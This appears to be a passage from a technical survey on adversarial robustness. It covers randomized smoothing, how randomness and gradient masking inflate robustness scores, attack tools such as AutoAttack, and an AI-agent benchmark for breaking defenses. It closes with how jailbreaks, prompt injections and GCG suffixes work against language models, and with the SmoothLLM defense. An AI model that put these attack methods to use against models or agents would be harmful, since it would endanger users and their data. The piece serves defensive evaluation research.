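The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. All we know is that *f* answers "A" for 90% of the noisy copies of *x*. When an attacker shifts *x* by δ, the whole cloud of copies moves with it. In the worst case, all of *f*'s wrong answers lie on the side the cloud moves toward, beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 1.28σ. After the shift, this worst possible *f* answers "A" with probability

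$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of length 0.4 lowers this from 90% to 68%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. For any other *f* that starts at 90%, it stays at least as high under the same shift, so no shift shorter than 0.64 can change the majority.

The proof uses only how often *f* gives each answer, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. If *f* handles noise badly, the radius is just small.

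### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to *g*, which is deterministic. For a given image, *p_A* and *p_B* are fixed numbers, even though we estimate them from random samples. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* contrasts this with DiffPure, which normally classifies a single random draw and therefore has no such guarantee. A diffusion model can still be part of a smoothed classifier, and Liu and Wei cite work that obtained useful certificates this way.

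To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues guess the top class from 100 noisy copies, then use 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence limit for *p_A*. They take one minus that limit as *p_B*. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

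The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs, with the best σ for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A change of Euclidean length 1 could move a single color value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. That is small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget, which lets the attacker move every value by 8 steps. On CIFAR-10, moving every value by 8 steps has a length of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, *f* would have to be right on about 99.975% of noisy copies. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the length is 12.2, far beyond anything in the table.

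The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong. In everyday use, the system takes far fewer noisy copies and abstains when the vote is too close. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet images when using 100 copies and on 1% when using 10,000. An attacker can force frequent abstentions, even within the certified radius, by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

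When the system does answer, the chance that it gives a different class from *g* is at most 0.1%. That limit applies to each prediction separately, so over 1,000 submissions of the same image, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as 63%.

### Submitting the same image again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who keeps submitting the same image until the system gets it wrong. This attacker needs no gradients and only has to see the label. Lucas and colleagues call the effect the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

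If the system classifies the image correctly with probability *p*, and each run uses fresh noise, the image survives *N* submissions with probability

$$p^N$$

At *p* = 0.99, this falls to 37% after 100 submissions.

Lucas and colleagues compared drawing fresh noise for each prediction with drawing the noise once and reusing it. Suppose there are 1,000 images, each with probability *p* = 0.99 of being classified correctly. With fixed noise, the system gets about 10 images wrong, and they are the same ones every time. With fresh noise, about 634 images will have been misclassified at least once after 100 submissions each.

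They state that the fixed version is at least as good for every image, but this is true only on average, because fresh noise would often classify the 10 unlucky images correctly. An attacker who doesn't care which image gets through can look for those 10. Trying 100 different images gives a 63% chance of finding one, the same chance of success as submitting one image 100 times against fresh noise. Fixing the noise therefore helps most when the attacker needs one particular input to succeed.

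Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated submissions lowered the accuracy of smoothing with fresh noise, but not with fixed noise. Apart from the noise, the images were unaltered, so the noise caused all the failures.

However, the simulated system always returned the most common class. Abstaining on close votes, as Cohen and colleagues do, should prevent many of these failures. Using more noisy copies per vote would also help. Suppose *f* is right on 60% of an image's noisy copies and gives the same wrong class for the rest. A vote of 100 copies is right about 97% of the time, so the chance that all of 100 submissions are classified correctly is only about 6%. With 1,000 copies, the chance of an error is below one in a billion per submission.

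### What happens when the noise is fixed

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness was not the source of robustness in any of the defenses they studied, even against a white-box attacker. They built fixed-noise versions of three defenses and attacked them with PGD.

For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used at least five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to averaging, which both versions share.

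The second defense adds noise to an image and then uses an energy-based model to make it more realistic. Its two versions performed nearly identically at four limits on the size of the attacker's change. But the defense may have had little robustness to lose. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, reported only 12.55% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ten cleaning steps and an attack aimed only at the classifier.

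DiffPure gave a different result, with 67% robust accuracy using one fixed noise draw, 83% alternating between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Three alternating draws did as well as fresh noise. Because 67% is most of 88%, Lucas and colleagues conclude that the deterministic part of the cleaning provides most of the robustness. But the 21-point loss from fixing the noise contradicts the broader claim that the robustness does not come from randomness.

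The test probably also understated the loss. The attack barely worked on the random version, which kept 88% accuracy, close to DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images. Later attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy to a little over 40%. The 83% figure is also too high for an attacker who knows the two draws and their order, because that attacker can aim at the next draw as if it were the only one.

Lucas and colleagues also describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random part. The standard version adds more noise during the cleaning, so if their code left that noise free to vary, the "fixed" version was still random. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested the two kinds of noise separately on CIFAR-10, using a DiffPure-style purifier:

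| What the attacker knows about the noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during cleaning | 35.25% |
| Both parts | 16.80% |

The attacker gained little from knowing only the starting noise, but knowing both parts cut accuracy by almost two-thirds. Liu and Wei found a similar drop when they fixed all the noise during both the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 86%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. An attacker who averaged over many draws without knowing the one used in the test had lowered accuracy only to 59.3% on CIFAR-10 and 59.0% on ImageNet.

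For diffusion purifiers, then, most of the measured robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the draw, which can be fixed as long as it is secret. Liu and Wei also built adversarial examples for one fixed draw and tested them on another, and accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet. A secret fixed draw can therefore stop a single attempt about as well as fresh noise can. But if an attacker learns it, the defense stays weak until its owner changes the draw. With fresh noise, learning a past draw doesn't help the attacker because the system has already moved on to a new one.

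Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing loses its certificate if the attacker knows the fixed noise. The attacker can then search for a change that works on exactly those noisy copies. Their own attack didn't benefit from this knowledge, but a stronger one might.

A majority vote over a large enough fixed set of random settings can recover much of the guarantee. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that if the settings are drawn at random in advance, the vote has, with high probability, an adversarial loss close to that of the original random classifier. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker, because the chance that the vote is misleading on any one altered image shrinks exponentially as votes are added. If the attacker can change each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image in steps of 1/255, up to 8/255 in either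 direction, the natural logarithm of the number of options is about 8,700. The theorem would then call for thousands of votes, which is a lot of computation but not an unreasonable amount.

Fixing the noise also helps with testing, because the same input then always gives the same result. Lucas and colleagues suggest checking every point on a grid within a slice of one to six dimensions around an image, then running PGD in the same slice. On the k-winners-take-all defense, which is already deterministic, the grid found 95% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, but one run of PGD found only 63%. On an undefended model, one run of PGD found 92%. PGD's lower rate on the defended model is a sign of gradient masking, although a small slice can easily contain no adversarial examples when the full space has many.

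### How to count a success

Noise in a randomized defense can easily look like a successful attack. One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study of adaptive attacks was a generative classifier, which scored each class by drawing ten random codes and checking how well they reproduced the image and its label. A few thousand random changes per image cut its accuracy on MNIST below 50%. But the attackers then found that it also misclassified unaltered images on 5% to 10% of submissions. At those rates, submitting an unaltered image 20 times produces at least one error 64% to 88% of the time.

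The classifier also had a real weakness. The attackers used 100 random codes instead of ten while searching for adversarial examples, and cut its accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their best adversarial examples on MNIST worked 90% of the time. When they held the random codes constant, accuracy on unaltered images did not change, but a simple attack succeeded on every image.

Hill and colleagues think it is unfair to count a chance error as a successful attack. They define the defended classifier as the average over all random draws, which is deterministic, and count an attack as successful only if it changes that average. With their own energy-based purifier, many images got varying labels after averaging over about 10 runs but settled on the correct label after about 150.

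Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, also rule out repeated attempts. They describe an attack as a formal game in which the attacker may query the classifier freely but may submit only one altered version of each original image for scoring. They call resubmission a "trivial" attack that would artificially raise the success rate, whereas Lucas and colleagues treat it as the threat.

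The choice of rule can decide whether a defense looks safe or broken. Suppose an altered image fools a random system on 30% of runs, and the tester runs the system 11 times:

| An attack succeeds if | Chance | Threat that fits the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A single run is wrong | 30% | The attacker gets one attempt, as at a staffed border gate |
| At least one of 11 runs is wrong | 98% | Retries are free and one success is enough, as with an upload filter |
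| Most of the 11 runs are wrong | 7.8% | The system itself takes a majority vote over 11 runs |
| All 11 runs are wrong | 0.0002% | The attacker must succeed every time, as in every frame of a video |

The rule proposed by Hill and colleagues suits a system that actually averages enough runs. If the owner runs the defense only once to save computation, the attacker's chance of success is 30%, not 7.8%. Voting can also help the attacker. If each run were wrong 70% of the time, a majority of the 11 runs would be wrong 92% of the time.

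The rule also affects what a theoretical result means in practice. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defense as a game and proves that, for any given deterministic classifier, some random classifier can outperform it. The paper reports 55% accuracy for its random defense under an adaptive PGD attack on CIFAR-10, against 42% for adversarial training, though both figures are upper bounds.

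Randomness can help against a single attack attempt, but the advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose one classifier fails only when the attacker brightens an image, and another fails only when the attacker darkens it. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always succeeds. Flipping a coin to choose between them on each attempt halves the attacker's chance of success on that attempt, but the defense survives ten attempts with the same image only about 0.1% of the time.

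A tester who counts any error as a success should also submit unaltered images the same number of times. At a 5% error rate, 43% of ordinary images would fail at least once in 11 runs, so chance could account for much of the 98%. Those failures still matter to the owner of an upload filter, but they don't show that the attacker's changes work.

The most useful result to publish is the failure rate for each image, because readers can use it to calculate the risk for any number of attempts. An average over all images is not enough, because an average of 1% could mean that every image fails on 1% of runs or that 1% of images fail every time. After 100 submissions of each image, 63% of images would have failed at least once in the first case, but only 1% in the second. The same distinction matters for a chatbot that samples a new answer each time it receives the same prompt.

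## Errors the tests shared and checks that catch them

The defenses in the previous sections work in different ways, but their original tests failed for only a few reasons. The table lists the main error in each test, though several tests had more than one. "Weak substitute attack" means the testers ran an easier attack instead of a strong attack on the complete defense.

| Defense | Main error | What went wrong |
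|---|---|---|
| Single-step adversarial training | Too few steps | One step, as in training |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Too few steps | One step in most tests, never more than four |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Too few steps | Ten steps, each a tenth of the budget |
| Defensive distillation | Wrong gradient | Limited precision turned it into zero |
| Defense-GAN | Wrong gradient | No useful gradient through a 200-step search |
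| Intrinsic-dimensionality detector | Wrong gradient | Left out changes of neighbor |
| Error-correcting codes | Wrong gradient | Numerically unstable logarithms |
| k-winners-take-all | Wrong gradient | Left out jumps in the loss |
| Barrage of random transforms | Wrong gradient | Poor imitations of the transformations |
| DiffPure | Wrong gradient | Inaccurately rebuilt intermediate images |
| Energy-based purifier | Wrong gradient | Identity function in place of 1,500 steps |
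| Random resizing and padding | Too few random draws | 21 patterns fixed in advance |
| ME-Net | Too few random draws | One draw for each gradient |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Wrong objective | Raised scores that did not decide the outcome |
| New training loss | Wrong objective | Did not aim at the points that represent each class |
| The Odds are Odd | Wrong objective | Kept raising the confidence that triggers the detector |
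| Thermometer encoding | Weak substitute attack | Searched over codes |
| Input transformations | Weak substitute attack | Ignored the transformation |
| PixelDefend | Weak substitute attack | Ignored the purifier |
| Mixup inference | Weak substitute attack | Averaged several finished attacks |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Weak substitute attack | Standard attacks only |
| Sabre | Coding error | Code overwrote a useful gradient |

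A wrong gradient was the main error for eight of the 22 defenses. All six kinds of error inflate the measured robust accuracy, so testers can't tell from the score alone whether the defense stopped the attack or the attack malfunctioned. They need another result that would differ between the two cases.

### The five warning signs of 2018

In their study of the ICLR 2018 defenses, Athalye and colleagues listed five results that point to gradient masking. Most of them follow from one fact about worst cases. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of altered images open to one attacker, let *S′*(*x*) be the set open to another, and let *R* be the true robust accuracy against each. Then

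$$S(x)\subseteq S'(x)\ \text{for every } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(S')\le R(S)$$

An attacker with more options can always do at least as much damage as one with fewer. If an attack with more options does less damage in a test, it has missed adversarial examples.

One warning sign is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. An iterative attack could take one large step and stop, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck at a point where no small move raises the loss. The comparison is fair only if both attacks can change the image by the full amount allowed. In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image, and trying a smaller step size if the attack isn't making steady progress.

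Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, because someone who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. Averages can hide this problem. Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and a transferred attack fools it on 50. The order looks right. But if 20 of those 50 are images on which the gradient attack failed, the two attacks together fool the model on 80 images, and robust accuracy is at most 20% instead of 40%. The guide therefore recommends taking the worst result for each image before averaging:

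$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a}\ \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

where *a* runs over all the attacks tried. The images that only the black-box attack could break are worth studying, since they may show what is wrong with the gradient. The check is weakest on stochastic defenses, because randomness hampers gradient-free attacks too.

With no limit on the size of the change, every attack should eventually succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of something else. If an attack still succeeds less than 100% of the time, its search has failed, as happened with the intrinsic-dimensionality detector. This test is unusually informative because testers know the correct result in advance. The guide recommends plotting accuracy against the size limit and raising the limit until accuracy reaches zero.

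Random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks such as PGD miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest checking this by randomly sampling 100,000 or more images within the allowed perturbation. If any of them fools the model where PGD failed, PGD missed an adversarial example that was easy to find. But random search rarely succeeds, so finding nothing is weak evidence that PGD is working properly.

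The last sign is that a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the true attack success rate can't fall, and it should normally rise a good deal. This check also catches attacks set up with too few steps, or steps too small, to use the whole budget. An attack that takes ten steps of 1/255 from the original image can't move any color value by more than 10/255, so it gives the same result at every budget above that.

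### Passing all five checks

The signs are useful when they appear, but their absence proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless used the list as a pass-or-fail test. Its counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values. During adversarial training, the network learns how much noise to add. The paper that introduced this defense reported none of the five signs.

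Popovic and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise, using ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes and tested DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000. For the last column, they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S.

| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
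|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under plain PGD at 4/255, the noise seems to add almost 10 points to ResNet-50's robust accuracy. With EOT, the noisy network scores more than 6 points below the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found this pattern in all 16 versions they tried.

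The ResNet-50 results at 4/255 also suggest how such a defense can show no warning signs. A one-step attack left 71.24% accuracy and PGD left 60.60%, in the expected order. With EOT, the same attacks left 60.64% and 44.50%. The noise had weakened both attacks, so comparing them with each other did not reveal the problem.

The counterexample has one gap because Popovic and colleagues did not check their own networks for the signs. They relied on the original paper's claim that the defense shows none of them. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the list but concede that some masked gradients would still go undetected.

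### The 2019 guidelines

The guide by Carlini and colleagues has a much longer checklist. They included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the flaw. These are some of the checks that apply to the errors in the first table:

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few steps | Double the number of steps and see whether the attack success rate rises |
| Wrong gradient | Compare with gradient-free and transferred attacks, image by image |
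| Too few random draws | Fix the randomness, confirm that the attack works, then restore it gradually |
| Wrong objective | Attack toward each wrong class as well as away from the right one |
| Weak substitute attack | Attack the complete defense, from input to final answer |
| Coding error | Attack the same model with the defense removed, and publish the code and weights |

Testers can fix the randomness to check whether it is what stops an attack. If the attack still fails when the random draw never changes, something else is stopping it, and the tester should look for that fault. Testers can also remove the parts of the network that are supposed to protect it. If the network still looks robust, the attack is probably broken. Developers often make other changes to accommodate a defense, such as adding a layer, and one of these may disable the attack by accident.

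The guide also gives rough figures for how long an attack should run. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks with a step size of 1 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and in one published case a white-box attack needed a million steps. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues also reject limits on the attacker's computing power, at least below several thousand steps. A defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

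Carlini and colleagues warn against using the checklist as a test to pass. They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item, and note that multi-step adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses they knew, fails some items. The checklist depends on a tester who wants the attack to work, and they ask researchers who have just built a defense to try as hard as possible to defeat it. Few people can do this reliably with their own work, which is a good reason to use tools that leave the tester fewer decisions.

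### AutoAttack

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose its settings. It uses the same settings for every dataset, model and measure of perturbation size. Its two versions of PGD halve their step size automatically depending on how the loss changes, so a tester cannot choose a bad one.

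AutoAttack scores each image by the worst result from its four attacks. This helps on classifiers where one of the attacks fails badly, because in the experiments at least one always worked well. It also helps when two attacks have similar success rates but break different images, as in the example of 60 and 50 above.

AutoAttack's fixed settings prevent mistakes, but they also keep it from adapting to a particular defense. Its gradient attacks fail on a defense with a non-differentiable step unless someone adds BPDA. It also has trouble with stochastic defenses. On two networks that rotate each image at random, its mode for random models left accuracy 7.5 and 8.8 points higher than a tailored attack did. AutoAttack overrated the strongest barrage-style defense by far more, 79 points.

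### Adaptive AutoAttack

The tailored attacks came from Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They had noticed that experts who break defenses mostly recombine a small set of techniques, and built a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches through the combinations. It has three kinds of building block:

- Attack algorithms, with their settings and the number of random draws.
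- Changes to the network, which either delete a layer or use BPDA to replace its gradient.
- Objectives, such as raising the loss or copying the scores of an ordinary image from another class.

The program first looks for changes that make the network easier to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left. Next, it searches for a second attack that works on the images where the first one failed, and then for a third. It uses the altered network only to find candidates, which count as successes only if they also fool the real defense.

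Of 24 defended CIFAR-10 models, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack on ten and did about equally well on the other 14. The table shows some of the results for its standard settings.

| Defense | Budget | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, highest-scoring version | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
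| Adversarial training with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| JPEG compression and distorted output scores | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Detector that rejects unconfident answers | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |

The two tools' results differed by at most 0.08 points on five networks that used variants of adversarial training. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for the kind of model that RobustBench mostly ranks. The large differences came from defenses that add other mechanisms, and testers most need a tailored attack for those defenses.

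In the row with JPEG compression, the program detected a masked gradient without help. The underlying network has about 5% robust accuracy. Compressing the image and distorting the output scores appeared to triple that figure. When the program deleted the distorting layer during its search, accuracy fell back to 5.24%.

The k-winners-take-all row shows that a short time limit can make a defense look stronger than it is. Yao and colleagues normally allowed each attack 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, depending on the model. When they allowed 30 seconds, accuracy on that defense fell from 63.56% to 17.70%. Using eight attacks in a row instead of three also lowered the detector's result from 39.54% to 26.87%, below the 31.6% that the detector's creators had reached with a hand-built attack.

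The program can only combine techniques already built into it. On another defense, an attack designed by hand had reduced accuracy to 0% using a method the program lacked, while the program reduced it only to 3.07%. Yao and colleagues expect that experts will still be needed to invent new kinds of attack. Their search also selected the usual training loss, which most testers use by default, less often than objectives based on the gap between scores.

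### Testing the attack

Another approach is to check whether the attack is working before trusting its result. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) proposed six measurements that a program can take while an attack runs, each with a suggested fix. One detects when an attack finds an adversarial example partway through but returns a later image that doesn't work, so the test records a failure even though the attack succeeded. The researchers tested the indicators on more than 15 models from three application areas.

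The 2019 guide advised researchers to try a new attack on a model they had deliberately made insecure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this advice into a general test. Researchers slightly change a defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, then run the attack from the defense's original evaluation. An attack that can't find these planted examples is too weak to show anything about the unmodified network. For 11 of 13 published defenses, the original attack failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defenses passed it.

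For example, in the rounded classifier from the first section, the input 0.25 is safe with a budget of 0.08, because an attacker can't push it past the threshold at 0.5. Suppose a tester lowers the threshold to 0.3. The model still labels 0.25 "low", but an attacker can now reach 0.33, which it labels "high". PGD never moves from 0.25, because the rounding makes the gradient zero, so it misses an adversarial example that the tester knows exists. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a planted example may be easier to find than a natural one.

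Even a good attack can fail because of the software that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget for each one. It then draws a second curve from the best result that any attack achieved at each budget. The closer an attack's curve is to this second curve, the higher its "optimality", up to 100%.

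One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Two testers could therefore run an attack with the same name on the same model and reach very different conclusions. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss, and they also found attacks that crash or mix up the numbering of the labels. A high score means only that an attack comes close to the best of the 102 attacks, and they could all fail on a new defense.

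### Can AI models break defenses unaided?

Writing an adaptive attack takes skilled people a lot of time, so an AI system that could do it would greatly reduce the labor of testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this ability. An AI agent receives the code of a defense, and optionally the paper, and must produce 1,000 adversarial images within the usual budget. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

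The benchmark has 51 defenses in the messy code that researchers released and 24 that experts had rewritten as exercises for a course. In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real-world defenses. The newest results, in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (July 2025), are better:

| Attacker | Exercises | Real-world code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
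| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Carlini, Rando and colleagues helped these agents by dividing the work into four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. General-purpose coding agents without this plan broke none of the defenses.

The stages also show where the agents failed. Of the 51 real-world defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, carried out a working one-step attack on 13 and completed the attack on 11. Many of the failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures were familiar ones. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that just added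 up the pixels. When an attack failed because the gradient was masked, the agents never found the correct fix.

All the models in the table are several generations old, so 37% probably understates what current models can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents invented new and stronger attack algorithms against language models, and argues that automated attack design should be the minimum standard for testing defenses.

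### Why the errors keep recurring

Better checks have existed since 2018, and researchers have kept publishing defenses that fail them. One reason is statistical and needs no carelessness or dishonesty. A researcher tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score. For each design,

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of images where the attack fails}$$

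where the last term counts only images that do have an adversarial example within the budget. Choosing the highest total favors designs that are robust, but also designs that break the attack.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 designs, each with a true robust accuracy of 5%, and the attack's failures are spread evenly between 0 and 60 points. Twenty random values divide that range into 21 gaps of equal average size, so the largest value lies on average one gap, or 2.9 points, below the top. The expected best score is

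$$5 + 60\cdot\frac{20}{21} \approx 62\%$$

The researcher publishes a defense with 62% measured robustness, but 57 of those points come from the attack's failures. The chance that at least one of the 20 designs scores above 50% is 99.7%. With only five designs, the expected best score is still 55%.

The same process also discards good designs. If one of the 20 were replaced with a design whose true robust accuracy is 45%, and the attack measured it almost correctly at 47%, at least one of the other 19 would score higher 99.9% of the time. Something like this may have happened with thermometer encoding, which seemed to raise the robust accuracy of adversarial training by 29 points but actually lowered it by about 17.

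The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how attack failures are distributed across the designs that researchers try. But the argument holds as long as the failures vary more than true robustness does. The most direct remedy is to use a better attack during development. If attack failures added at most 10 points to a design's score, the 5% designs would score at most 15%, and the researcher would keep the one at 47%.

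Researchers can also test a defense with a new attack after settling on its final design. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers set aside to check a trained model. The comparison holds only if the researchers don't then adjust the defense until it survives the attack. If they do, they need another new attack.

The burden of proof is also uneven, because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. When an attack fails, the cause is very often a correctable fault in the attack, according to the 2019 guide. Researchers look harder for errors in results they dislike. In the dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a creator of the defense found the bug that had made the attack look too strong. Most bugs in an attack make the defense look better, and the defense's creators have less reason to look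 for those.

Independent checks are scarce because they take a lot of work and bring little reward. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-tested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. For the ICLR 2018 study, the attackers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 varied defense papers with public code, but only 46 worked after a few hours of effort on each. The others failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

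Carlini, Rando and colleagues also report that the field doesn't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution. Several of them have written papers that break defenses, so they have an interest in the matter, but the publications fit their description. Major attack papers have covered eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses each. A faulty result can therefore go uncorrected for years until someone collects enough similar ones to fill a paper.

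They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Their search found 1,652 papers that appeared to propose or study defenses. These numbers don't give a failure rate for the whole field, because attackers choose their targets and most defenses have probably never been independently attacked.

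## Language-model defenses that relied on randomness, secrets or weak attacks

Large language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker might instruct an agent, a model that can act through software tools, to delete files or send out private data. Neither attack has a perturbation budget, because the attacker may write any text.

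### Why gradient attacks are weak on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a vector of numbers *e*, called an embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to that vector predicts what would happen if the attacker swapped one token for another:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})^{\top}\,\nabla_e L$$

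The prediction is reliable only for small changes. A pixel value can change by one step out of 255, but there are no intermediate values between tokens, so every swap is a large change and the prediction is often wrong.

The standard gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to suggest token swaps, then tests them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens, which the attacker adds to a forbidden request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such suffixes. A CIFAR-10 image has far more allowed versions, but PGD can usually search them by following the gradient directly, which GCG can't do.

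GCG can do poorly even when there is no defense. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tested prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Plainly stating the attacker's request worked 11.2% of the time, GCG raised this to 23.0%, and a random attack with an equivalent number of queries reached 30.0%. On an image classifier, a random search that beats a gradient attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, but here there was no defense to mask the gradients. GCG struggled partly because it pushes a model to begin its answer with agreement, while this kind of injection needs a correctly formed tool command. A failed GCG attack is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe.

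### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted randomized smoothing to text in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that GCG's suffixes stop working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It judges whether each answer is harmful, takes a majority vote, and returns one of the answers that agree with the vote.

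Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both figures below 1%. It did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

SmoothLLM also came with a formal guarantee. Let α be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a harmful answer. The defense succeeds if at least half the copies are harmless, which has probability

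$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it stops working exactly when *k* or more of its characters change. If *k* is 5 and a 168-character prompt ends in a 95-character suffix, changing 10% of the prompt alters at least five characters of the suffix in about 99% of copies, so a vote of ten copies practically never fails.

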